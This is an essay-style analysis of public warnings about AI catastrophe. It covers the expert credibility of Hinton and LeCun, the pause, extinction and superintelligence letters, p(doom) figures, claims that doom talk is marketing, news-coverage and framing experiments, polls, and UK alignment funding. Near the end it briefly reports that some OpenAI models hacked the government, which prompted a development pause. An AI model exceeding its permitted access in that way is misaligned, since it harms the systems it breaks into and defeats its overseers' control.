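Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI. Knowing how these systems learn doesn't tell them how governments would respond to a rogue system or whether a virus it designed would work. LeCun has the same credentials and is far less worried about AI catastrophe. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that Hinton and LeCun disagree so much that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

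Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, which makes it hard to accuse him of promoting his employer. LeCun was leading AI research at Meta at the time, and Meta had an interest in keeping the public calm about AI. Politicians notice Hinton's standing. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders telling the BBC's *Newsnight* that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen to the experts, and naming Hinton as one of them.

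Company heads such as Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic know things outsiders can't, including what their unreleased models can do. They also have the most to gain or lose, since a warning may affect their company's value and reputation and the rules it and its rivals have to follow. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described the central question in Musk's lawsuit as whether either man could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control. But governments listen to company heads. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind met President Biden to discuss regulation, and Altman then told a Senate subcommittee that if the technology went wrong, it could "go quite wrong".

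Departing insiders know how a company behaves and what its staff say in private, though a junior employee may see only a small part of this. They usually give up a good salary and sometimes take a legal risk. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2024 complaint to the US financial regulator in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety. Resigning is good evidence that a speaker is sincere, but it doesn't show that their claims are correct. Ball observes that the claims Jacob Coxon made when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 had been around for years, yet his resignation set off a frenzied public debate.

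### Three open letters

An open letter lets these people benefit from one another's standing. Little-known researchers get press coverage by signing alongside Musk, who gains the visible support of a thousand researchers. Organisers also think about timing. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a June 2015 email in which Altman told Musk he wanted to hold back a letter on regulation until their new laboratory was under way. He offered to leave Musk off the list and expected more people to support the letter once it was out.

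Three letters have done most to bring AI catastrophe to public notice since ChatGPT appeared.

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2023 | May 2023 | October 2025 |
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety | Future of Life Institute |
| Demand | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold |
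| Well-known signatories | Musk, Wozniak, Stuart Russell | Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei | Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon |
| Signatures | More than 1,100 in the first reports, later 31,810 | More than 350 at launch | More than 15,000 on the first day, later 134,015 |

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked whether people should automate fulfilling jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or let machines flood the world with propaganda. It called for a public and verifiable pause, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies would not stop. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI-generated material, liability for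 harm and public money for safety research.

The signatories also cited OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems. They agreed, and said that point had come.

The letter raised so many worries and proposed so many remedies that almost everyone could find something in it to support and something to attack. Nine days after the letter's official publication date, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the institute didn't want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the proposal was far too weak. He wanted governments to shut down advanced AI development altogether and to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre if necessary.

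Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, took the opposite approach and published a statement of one 22-word sentence. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, told the *New York Times* that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) quotes him as saying that a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message.

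Hendrycks also wanted to show researchers that others shared their concern, and the statement's brevity helped. He thought that many worried privately but assumed that only a handful of "doomers" agreed with them. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* describes the aim as creating "common knowledge", meaning that people know others share a concern and know that those others know it too. Someone who fears looking foolish can speak more easily after Hinton and Bengio have signed. The center first showed the sentence to Hinton and a few other prominent researchers. It then reached the big AI companies, where some employees added their names.

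The signatories included the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, a former UN disarmament chief and professors who study pandemics, as well as three heads of leading AI companies. The Center for AI Safety verified the names by email or personal contact, and no leaders from Meta signed, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The one-sentence statement gives no probability, date or course of action, so supporters of a ban on advanced AI and people who only want a slightly larger research budget can both sign it in good conscience.

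The superintelligence statement is almost as short, at 30 words, but it demands a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Hardin (2026) announced the statement on the institute's behalf in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The announcement is now dated March 2026, but the statement launched on 22 October 2025.

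The organisers had clearly considered which people each signatory would attract. Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and the Future of Life Institute asked in its newsletter who would have predicted that. The announcement also names evangelical leaders, a papal adviser and the musician will.i.am. Bloomberg Government's headline, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), named the prince before Hinton, a Nobel laureate.

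Signatories disagree about whether the statement calls for a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Both descriptions are defensible because the statement doesn't specify what would satisfy either of its conditions for lifting the prohibition. If experts continue to disagree as much as Hinton and LeCun do, a prohibition that waits for consensus could last for decades.

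Company heads seem more willing to sign when they don't have to change anything. Roose noted that the pause letter had few signatures from the leading laboratories. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the extinction statement, which required nothing of them, and Hardin's announcement of the proposed prohibition names none of the three. One would expect this pattern if they were protecting their businesses, but also if they thought the danger was real and that stopping alone would give the lead to somebody worse.

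### What a signature means

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students, asked people who had signed the pause letter whether they believed what was in it. Newspapers tend to count signatures as though every signatory did. Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred signatories who had public addresses, along with nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories, including professors, engineers, lawyers and company heads on five continents.

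Almost none of these signatories had much hope that the letter would lead to a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed expected one. Most of them also didn't share the letter's worst fears. One anonymous signatory hadn't read all of it. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the letter's request and the reasons it gave were wrong.

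The letter's signatories signed because they thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted someone to notice. Alan Winfield, who works on robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators and said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference by themselves. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, hoped the letter would give cautious companies some cover. Many worried more about misinformation, fraud, job losses or people becoming attached to chatbots than about extinction. A few were concerned about extinction, including James Koppel, a software researcher, who argued that even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity would be enough reason not to build more powerful systems.

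The study has obvious weaknesses. It was a course project, about three-quarters of the people contacted didn't contribute, and those who did may have been unusually keen to explain their reservations. Struckman and Kupiec also write of "a large majority" without giving a figure. The study doesn't establish what proportion of signatories feared extinction. Even the number of signatories is uncertain, since Struckman and Kupiec put it at more than 50,000 within two months, while the institute's page later showed 31,810. But a few people like Vardi are enough to show that signing the pause letter is poor evidence of what someone believes.

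The extinction statement mentions no harm except extinction, so someone worried only about other harms has less reason to sign it than the pause letter. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), signed both. In his interview about the pause letter, he talked about propaganda, unreliable chatbots and products that companies had not tested properly. His signature on that letter shows only that he was worried. Signing the extinction statement shows that he also took extinction seriously, but not how likely he thought it was.

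### A number to quote

"P(doom)" is AI researchers' slang for a person's own estimate of the chance that AI will lead to disaster. It borrows the mathematical notation for the probability of an event. The term suits the news very well because a reporter can ask for the number in one question, print it in a headline and compare it with somebody else's. Viewers who couldn't follow an argument about machine goals can also understand a one-in-ten chance.

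In September 2026, the *Newsnight* presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton about an estimate by the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger that AI had a greater than 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. Hinton called the estimate "not unreasonable". According to Ball, Derbyshire replied, "Wow. Oh my god." The exchange offered no new evidence for the estimate, but it gave it a Nobel laureate's backing on television.

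Hubinger specified the outcome and the deadline, which many people who quote a p(doom) don't. Swoboda and colleagues found people on both sides of the debate using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. "Doom" is vaguer still, since it may mean that everyone dies, that civilisation collapses, or that people survive but lose control of their future. The cause might be a terrorist using AI or an AI acting on its own. The probability may also depend on an unstated condition, such as somebody building superintelligence or governments doing nothing to prevent the disaster.

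These choices can change the answer a great deal. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years. If that happens, she expects a 40 percent chance that people lose control of it, and if they do, a 50 percent chance that everyone dies. Her probability of extinction within ten years is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 percent. Her probability that people lose control is 20 percent, or 40 percent if an interviewer asks her to assume that superintelligence exists. She could honestly give any of these numbers as her p(doom), and if she gave a higher one in a later interview, a newspaper could report growing panic even though she hadn't changed her mind.

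Ball objects that Hubinger's figure seems "plucked out of thin air, which is not how probabilities work". He is right that nobody counted anything to get it, but people also use probabilities to express how strongly they believe something, as weather forecasters and gamblers do. We can check a weather forecaster by seeing whether it rained on about a tenth of the days for which she predicted a 10 percent chance of rain. Nobody can check predictions of human extinction this way. A p(doom) reflects how worried the speaker is, which is worth knowing when the speaker builds AI, but it doesn't measure the danger. It is useful to ask what would make the speaker raise or lower the number.

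### The charge that doom is advertising

Many sceptics think people in the industry talk like this because a technology that could kill everyone sounds very impressive. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, jokes in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that an AI able to end civilisation "can surely handle some work emails". He thinks the warnings can be "*both* alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speakers intend it, and doesn't claim that they are lies.

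Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, makes a harsher accusation for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors automated decision-making. He argues that executives used future dangers to distract politicians who were working on discrimination, deepfakes and other current problems. Put together, the two critics' case rests on four claims:

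- AI companies need enormous amounts of money.
- Investors and customers find a technology more attractive if it seems powerful enough to be dangerous.
- Warnings of extinction therefore bring in money.
- The warnings also protect companies from regulation of the harm that AI does now.

Nobody disputes that AI companies need money. Serazio points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering public share offerings that could value them at a trillion dollars.

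The idea that danger attracts buyers is plausible, but he gives no direct evidence for it, and some of his own research points the other way. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they emphasised empowerment and efficiency. The companies evidently don't think fear of extinction will persuade people to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. Investors may respond differently, since they are buying a stake in what AI might become, but someone would have to test that.

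Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence that talk of extinction had increased investment and found none. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation because it could have both encouraged investors and frightened researchers.

The claim about regulation is a version of the distraction hypothesis, which holds that talk of human extinction from AI draws concern or resources away from the harms AI does now. Kayser-Bril notes that cigarette companies insisted for decades that the evidence of harm was too weak, and that even the nuclear industry played down the risk of accidents. He concludes that AI executives have found a radically new strategy. Swoboda and colleagues use the same history to argue that the strategy would be strange. Companies usually minimise the dangers of their products because frightened voters and politicians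 want more regulation. Altman told senators that AI needed government intervention and supported licences for the most advanced models. One fair objection is that OpenAI could afford a licence more easily than a new competitor could, though this applies to almost any company that accepts regulation.

Kayser-Bril's best evidence is what people did after signing. He says that none of the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 kept to it. Musk announced xAI that July. But people who believe in a danger often fail to act on it when their rivals won't. Benjamin Kuipers, a signatory whom Kupiec interviewed, expected the companies to keep going because they didn't trust each other to stop. Kayser-Bril also reports that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement's wording in September 2023 and then praised the voluntary rules that American companies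 had drawn up. She had clearly heard the warning, but it is harder to tell whether she would have been tougher on the companies without it.

Ball attributes that statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. They signed it, but a nonprofit released it, and most of its ideas are older than either company. Good published his argument fifty years before OpenAI was founded, and Bostrom published his paperclip example twelve years before. Ball's subtitle, which calls AI doom "a story imposed by the AI industry itself", is therefore wrong about where the story came from, though AI companies may have done much to spread it.

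Swoboda and colleagues reply that many people with no share in an AI company give the same warnings, including academics, politicians and philanthropists who signed the extinction statement. This is a good answer to the claim that the warnings are a trick, although the defence isn't entirely disinterested either. One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised two of the three letters. The reply also doesn't answer Serazio's milder claim, because a professor with no investments could still help to sell AI by accident. But that claim applies even to sincere people who may be right, so it isn't a reason to think they are wrong.

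A speaker's motives don't determine whether a warning is true, but they do affect how much we learn from hearing it. If a company head would talk about extinction whether or not he believed in it, we learn very little from hearing him do so, and we have to go back to the arguments and experiments. Altman's warnings are slightly stronger evidence because in 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and asked governments to regulate it.

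### Warnings that started companies

A few months later, on 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", and wrote the following month that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

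Musk testified at the trial that he had asked Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, what would happen if AI wiped out humanity. He said Page replied that this would be fine so long as AI survived, then called him a "speciesist", meaning someone prejudiced in favour of his own species. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'," Musk said, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. He was suing OpenAI over its founding purpose, so he had a strong incentive to make that purpose sound noble. But he had expressed a similar fear in private ten years earlier, writing in February 2016 that DeepMind, which Google owned, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won.

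The emails make it hard to believe that OpenAI's founders invented their fears for the public, although Altman was writing to a rich man whose worries he knew about and whose help he wanted. They also show the founders using their good intentions as marketing, offering researchers the chance to be on the safe side of a dangerous race. When DeepMind tried to lure staff away with higher pay in December 2015, Altman reported that everyone felt great, because DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Musk wanted an announcement that would make the public root for them.

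Yudkowsky has spent years trying to stop people from building what DeepMind and OpenAI are trying to build, but he also helped both companies. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits him with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and quotes Altman calling him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, says that Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize.

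Nobody can say how much later the same systems would have arrived without him. Google was already paying for DeepMind's research, and large technology companies had many commercial reasons to invest in AI. But the founders' own explanation is that if AI is dangerous and nobody can stop it, people who trust themselves more than they trust Google have a reason to build it first. Amodei, who had read drafts of Altman's 2015 warnings, joined OpenAI and then left to co-found Anthropic. Musk decided that he couldn't trust OpenAI either, and now has his own AI company.

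## What the warnings do to news coverage and public opinion

In June 2023, a few weeks after the extinction statement, the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later, a *Washington Post* article called extinction by AI "a purely hypothetical risk". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people debate risk in public, quotes and criticizes both pieces.

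The editors relied on the distraction hypothesis. Warnings of extinction can distract the public only if they take up much of the news, the coverage makes people worry about extinction, and that worry replaces some of their concern about fraud, biased software or lost jobs. By 2025 researchers had some evidence on each of these conditions.

### How much of the news is about extinction

Little of the news coverage of AI was about catastrophe, at least up to October 2024. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) searched for English-language articles about AI published by national news outlets since January 2022. They retrieved 42,853 articles, but paywalls and missing pages blocked about three-quarters of those on their list. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out the articles that described a harmful effect of AI, summarise each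 harm and sort the harms into categories. That left 16,312 articles from 27 countries. One article could count in several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

| Kind of harm | Share of articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Loss of privacy, discrimination, copyright infringement |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, damage to mental health |
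| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse material, help with chemical or biological weapons |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, loss of control over AI |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

Among articles that described any harm, about one in fourteen mentioned an existential risk. Existential risk appeared in just under 3 percent of all the AI articles that Allaham and colleagues retrieved.

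The existential category is narrower than AI catastrophe because help with chemical or biological weapons falls under content safety. But even if every content safety article had been about weapons, the two categories together would have made up less than 16 percent, about half the share for legal and rights-related harms.

GPT-4o also made mistakes. Two of the researchers labelled 1,060 harms by hand, and the model put about 15 percent of them in a wrong and irrelevant category. These errors could move the share of existential harms by a few percentage points, but hardly enough to bring it close to the share of societal harms.

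More seriously, a count gives a front-page interview with Hinton the same weight as a passing remark in a story about chatbots. The sample also ends before *AI 2027*, the superintelligence statement and the insider warnings of September 2026, so the share may well have risen since.

Outlets on the right gave somewhat more space to existential risk than outlets on the left (9.1 percent of articles against 6.8 percent) and less to environmental harm (0.7 percent against 2.4 percent). European and Middle Eastern outlets paid the most attention to existential risk, and African outlets the least.

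Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) looked more closely at six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, using 12,385 articles from the same period. They collected the articles in much the same way, so their study is not really independent evidence. This time they had no separate category for extinction and grouped it with ordinary malfunctions under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That whole category appeared in 20 percent of American articles. Within it, right-leaning American outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind, while left-leaning ones wrote about crude guardrails that users can easily break.

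Even right-leaning American outlets covered other subjects much more often. Deliberate misuse of AI appeared in 43.1 percent of their articles, and discrimination and toxic content in 36.1 percent. Much of this coverage was about politics, including fears that the government would "make AI woke" and complaints that chatbots favoured left-wing newspapers.

So doom did not dominate the news in this period, judging by the number of articles. The critics of mid-2023 thought it did, perhaps because they had just lived through several weeks when extinction was a prominent story. This would be an example of the availability heuristic, which affects people who doubt the warnings as well as people who believe them.

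### Five headlines about the end of the world

A small amount of coverage could still distract people if it frightened them enough. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ. Each participant read five headlines about AI's existential risks, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or, in the control group, none.

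Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In February 2024 Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. They later realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons two separate questions, one about how likely each outcome was within ten years and one about how significant it would be. In June they put all three questions to 4,800 Americans. They had registered their hypotheses in advance, which stops researchers from choosing hypotheses to fit the results.

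The table shows how much the existential headlines changed average ratings.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

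The headlines made existential harm seem slightly more plausible. The average rating rose by 0.25 on a five-point scale, equivalent to a quarter of readers moving up one step and the rest not changing their rating.

Only one of the six results in the lower three rows is negative, whereas we would expect negative numbers there if the distraction hypothesis were true of these readers. With dozens of hypotheses, a few differences will look real by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. Both increases in the first row remained statistically significant after the correction, as did the 0.18 increase for immediate harm in February. That last result is the opposite of distraction, since reading about one kind of danger from AI seems to have made people slightly readier to believe in others.

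The fall of 0.42 deserves attention because it only narrowly failed the corrected test, with a P value of 0.051 against the usual limit of 0.05. The June study is a better reason to discount it than the failed test. The same rating rose by 0.11 in June, and the reported P value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which makes a fall as large as May's very unlikely. But the June participants were all American, while half of the May participants were British, so the June study could not have detected any change among British readers.

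Regardless of what they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. But they rated the impact of the two as about equal. Anyone who took human extinction literally would presumably rate its impact far above that of biased software, so perhaps participants were picturing something milder, or the scale, which stopped at ten, didn't let them rate extinction much higher.

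This is good evidence that a warning about extinction doesn't make readers dismiss the harm AI does now, at least right after they read it. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

Five headlines are much less exposure than months of coverage. The participants had also lived through 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement were in the news. If that coverage had already distracted people, it would have distracted the control group too, and the experiment would not have detected the effect.

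Ratings also differ from priorities, because someone can rate two dangers nine out of ten but can rank only one of them first. When defence rose in the rankings in Iyengar, Peters and Kinder's experiment, other problems must have moved down, even if nobody thought they were less serious than before.

Officials and funders nearly always have to choose among priorities, whether they are ministers with time for one bill or foundations with a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, counts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats the effects on funding, regulatory attention and institutional agendas as open questions. Critics who say that extinction crowds out other subjects in research or government, and people who disagree with them, therefore need evidence from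 those institutions.

### What makes people want to act

Campaigners want people to act as well as worry. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 people four randomly chosen messages at a time and asked which was the most compelling and which was the least. Each person did this 15 times.

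Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. Those about inequality and mental health did poorly, and those about existential risk came last.

Existential risk was the weakest or second-weakest theme for most groups, but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's summary, which calls it the weakest theme "across all demographics", makes the results sound a little more uniform than they are.

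A test like this can only compare the messages with one another. The lowest-ranked message might still persuade some people, and the top one might persuade hardly anyone to make a phone call. In the researchers' focus groups, for example, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought that retraining was their own responsibility.

Each theme was also represented by only three messages, so a single message could skew its result. One of the mental health messages was about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, and respondents disliked it so much that it pulled down the theme's average. Without it, people picked the mental health messages as best about as often as worst. Different wording might also have raised the average for extinction or lowered it for children.

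Trippenbach and colleagues believe that the danger of extinction is real, and they say openly that they want to mobilise the public. They plan to campaign first on jobs and children, and to win laws on safety testing, independent audits and liability that would also help to prevent a catastrophe. They would draw attention to present dangers as a way of dealing with a distant one, whereas critics complain that extinction warnings take attention away from present dangers. They admit that the plan could fail, because a campaign about chatbots and teenage suicide might produce only age limits.

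These aims could have biased the test in either direction. People who fear extinction have no obvious wish to find that nobody responds to warnings about it. But the researchers presented the test as validation of a strategy drawn from their own earlier survey, so they weren't neutral about the result.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that any of this explains reactions to AI. One of their examples makes the first explanation doubtful. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, reminded a huge audience of death, and they credit it with affecting both opinion and policy. They reply that viewers in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the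 Second World War. If so, the problem is more that people have nothing to compare an AI catastrophe with than that they can't bear to think about mass death.

Google searches fit that reading. Searches for "AI extinction" rose from a very low base to a peak when the extinction statement came out in May 2023. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher in August 2025, after reports about the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. People may search for a shocking story without wanting a law, so this is only a hint, but the reports of one boy's death seem to have raised public interest in regulation more than the warnings of human extinction did.

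### Agreeing with a pollster

According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, 73 percent of American adults are concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 38 percent are very concerned.

That is a lot of people, but the question is easy to say yes to. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent could honestly claim to be somewhat concerned about what AI "could potentially" do. The pollster also raised the subject, so the answers measure agreement and are very weak evidence of salience.

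AI usually ranks low when researchers ask about it alongside other problems. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among other concerns. Yet in various polls at the time, about 60 percent of people said they worried about losing control of AI.

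Ipsos found a similar gap in the United States in 2026. More than 60 percent of both Republicans and Democrats thought AI development should slow down, but AI did not rank near the top when interviewers asked people what was on their minds.

A person may believe that AI could end humanity and still vote based on the cost of rent, because rent is a more immediate concern. This weakens the pressure on politicians to act on AI. Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86 percent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. But a senator who ignores them may lose few votes if hardly any of them were going to vote based on AI.

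The wording of a question also affects which danger people seem to fear. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents doing so on their own. That fits the message test, where warnings about weapons did better than warnings about extinction. A headline saying that three-quarters of Americans fear for human survival can easily give the impression that they all fear AI acting on its own.

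### From losing jobs to losing control

Job loss has been the obvious worry for most of the time that pollsters have asked about chatbots. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, 71 percent of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people in March 2026 and found that 79 percent were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing jobs to AI.

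In that survey, 56 percent were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52 percent were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year for any reason. The first number ought not to be higher, because losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job. Concern is not quite the same as probability, and some people may particularly resent losing their work to a machine. Still, naming a cause appears to have made the loss more worrying, much as mentioning an invasion of Poland made a diplomatic break seem more likely to Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters in Istanbul.

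In *Roundup #89*, the economics writer Smith (2026) describes polling by Echelon Insights on Americans' fears about AI. Earlier in the year they had mostly feared for jobs, but by the autumn they worried more that AI was becoming too powerful for people to control. Echelon did not ask whether AI might destroy humanity on purpose, so respondents worried about control may have had in mind anything from an unreliable chatbot to a machine takeover. It did ask about bioterrorism, which also worried them.

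This is a change in what people fear about AI. It doesn't show that AI moved up their list of national problems or that they stopped worrying about work. If a poll asks for one main concern, people who switch their answer from jobs to control of AI are no longer counted under jobs, even if they worry about work as much as before.

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) gives some reason to think that people have added a worry about control of AI without dropping their worry about jobs. Its interviewers asked 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September what the government's priorities on AI should be. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ortutay and Sanders's Associated Press report on the poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*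 (2026), describes loss of control as an increasingly pressing concern. It also quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry was still his job and who could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate all day and night.

After reading five headlines, participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment responded in much the same way, becoming more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about anything else. The polls can't establish this as an experiment can, but they cover a much longer period.

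The change may also limit how long the message test stays useful. Trippenbach and colleagues ran it in October 2025, when losing control of AI seemed more remote to most people. A message about control might do better now, but someone would have to test it.

Party differences depend heavily on the question. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. AP-NORC found a similar gap, with 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans saying that AI was developing too fast. But similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, and in Echelon's polling Trump voters and Harris voters were about equally worried about losing that control. A politician who campaigned on keeping AI under control would have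 supporters in both parties, though they might not care enough about the issue to turn out and vote.

All of these autumn polls came out soon after the insider warnings of September 2026, but the public was also hearing about things that AI systems had actually done. Smith mentions that OpenAI had recently paused development of its top models after some of them hacked the government. The timing of the polls therefore doesn't show how much of the change came from the warnings and how much from these events.

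In September, 53 percent of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, about the same as in March.

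## Effects on what researchers study

In February 2026 the British government announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. The signatories of a 2015 open letter had asked for research on the same kind of problem. Between the letter and the grants, the subject gained funders, fellowships and tests that companies run on their own models. The public warnings of 2023 did not start most of this, because many of its funders were already convinced by then.

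### Who pays for alignment research

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project fund opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). By February 2026 it had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, several philanthropic funds and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia also backed it. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, so the 60 awards went to about one in thirteen applicants. The funded projects include work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science.

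Hundreds of teams wrote proposals about alignment when there was money for it, which is good evidence that grants can change what researchers study. It is weaker evidence that warnings about extinction led to the grants. The government's announcement never mentions extinction, though it says that powerful models could become difficult "to anticipate or control". The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, mostly talked about trust, which he called one of the biggest barriers to people adopting AI. A minister could emphasize trust either out of a private fear of extinction or simply to get hospitals to use more AI.

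The announcement also promised a second round of grants that summer. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

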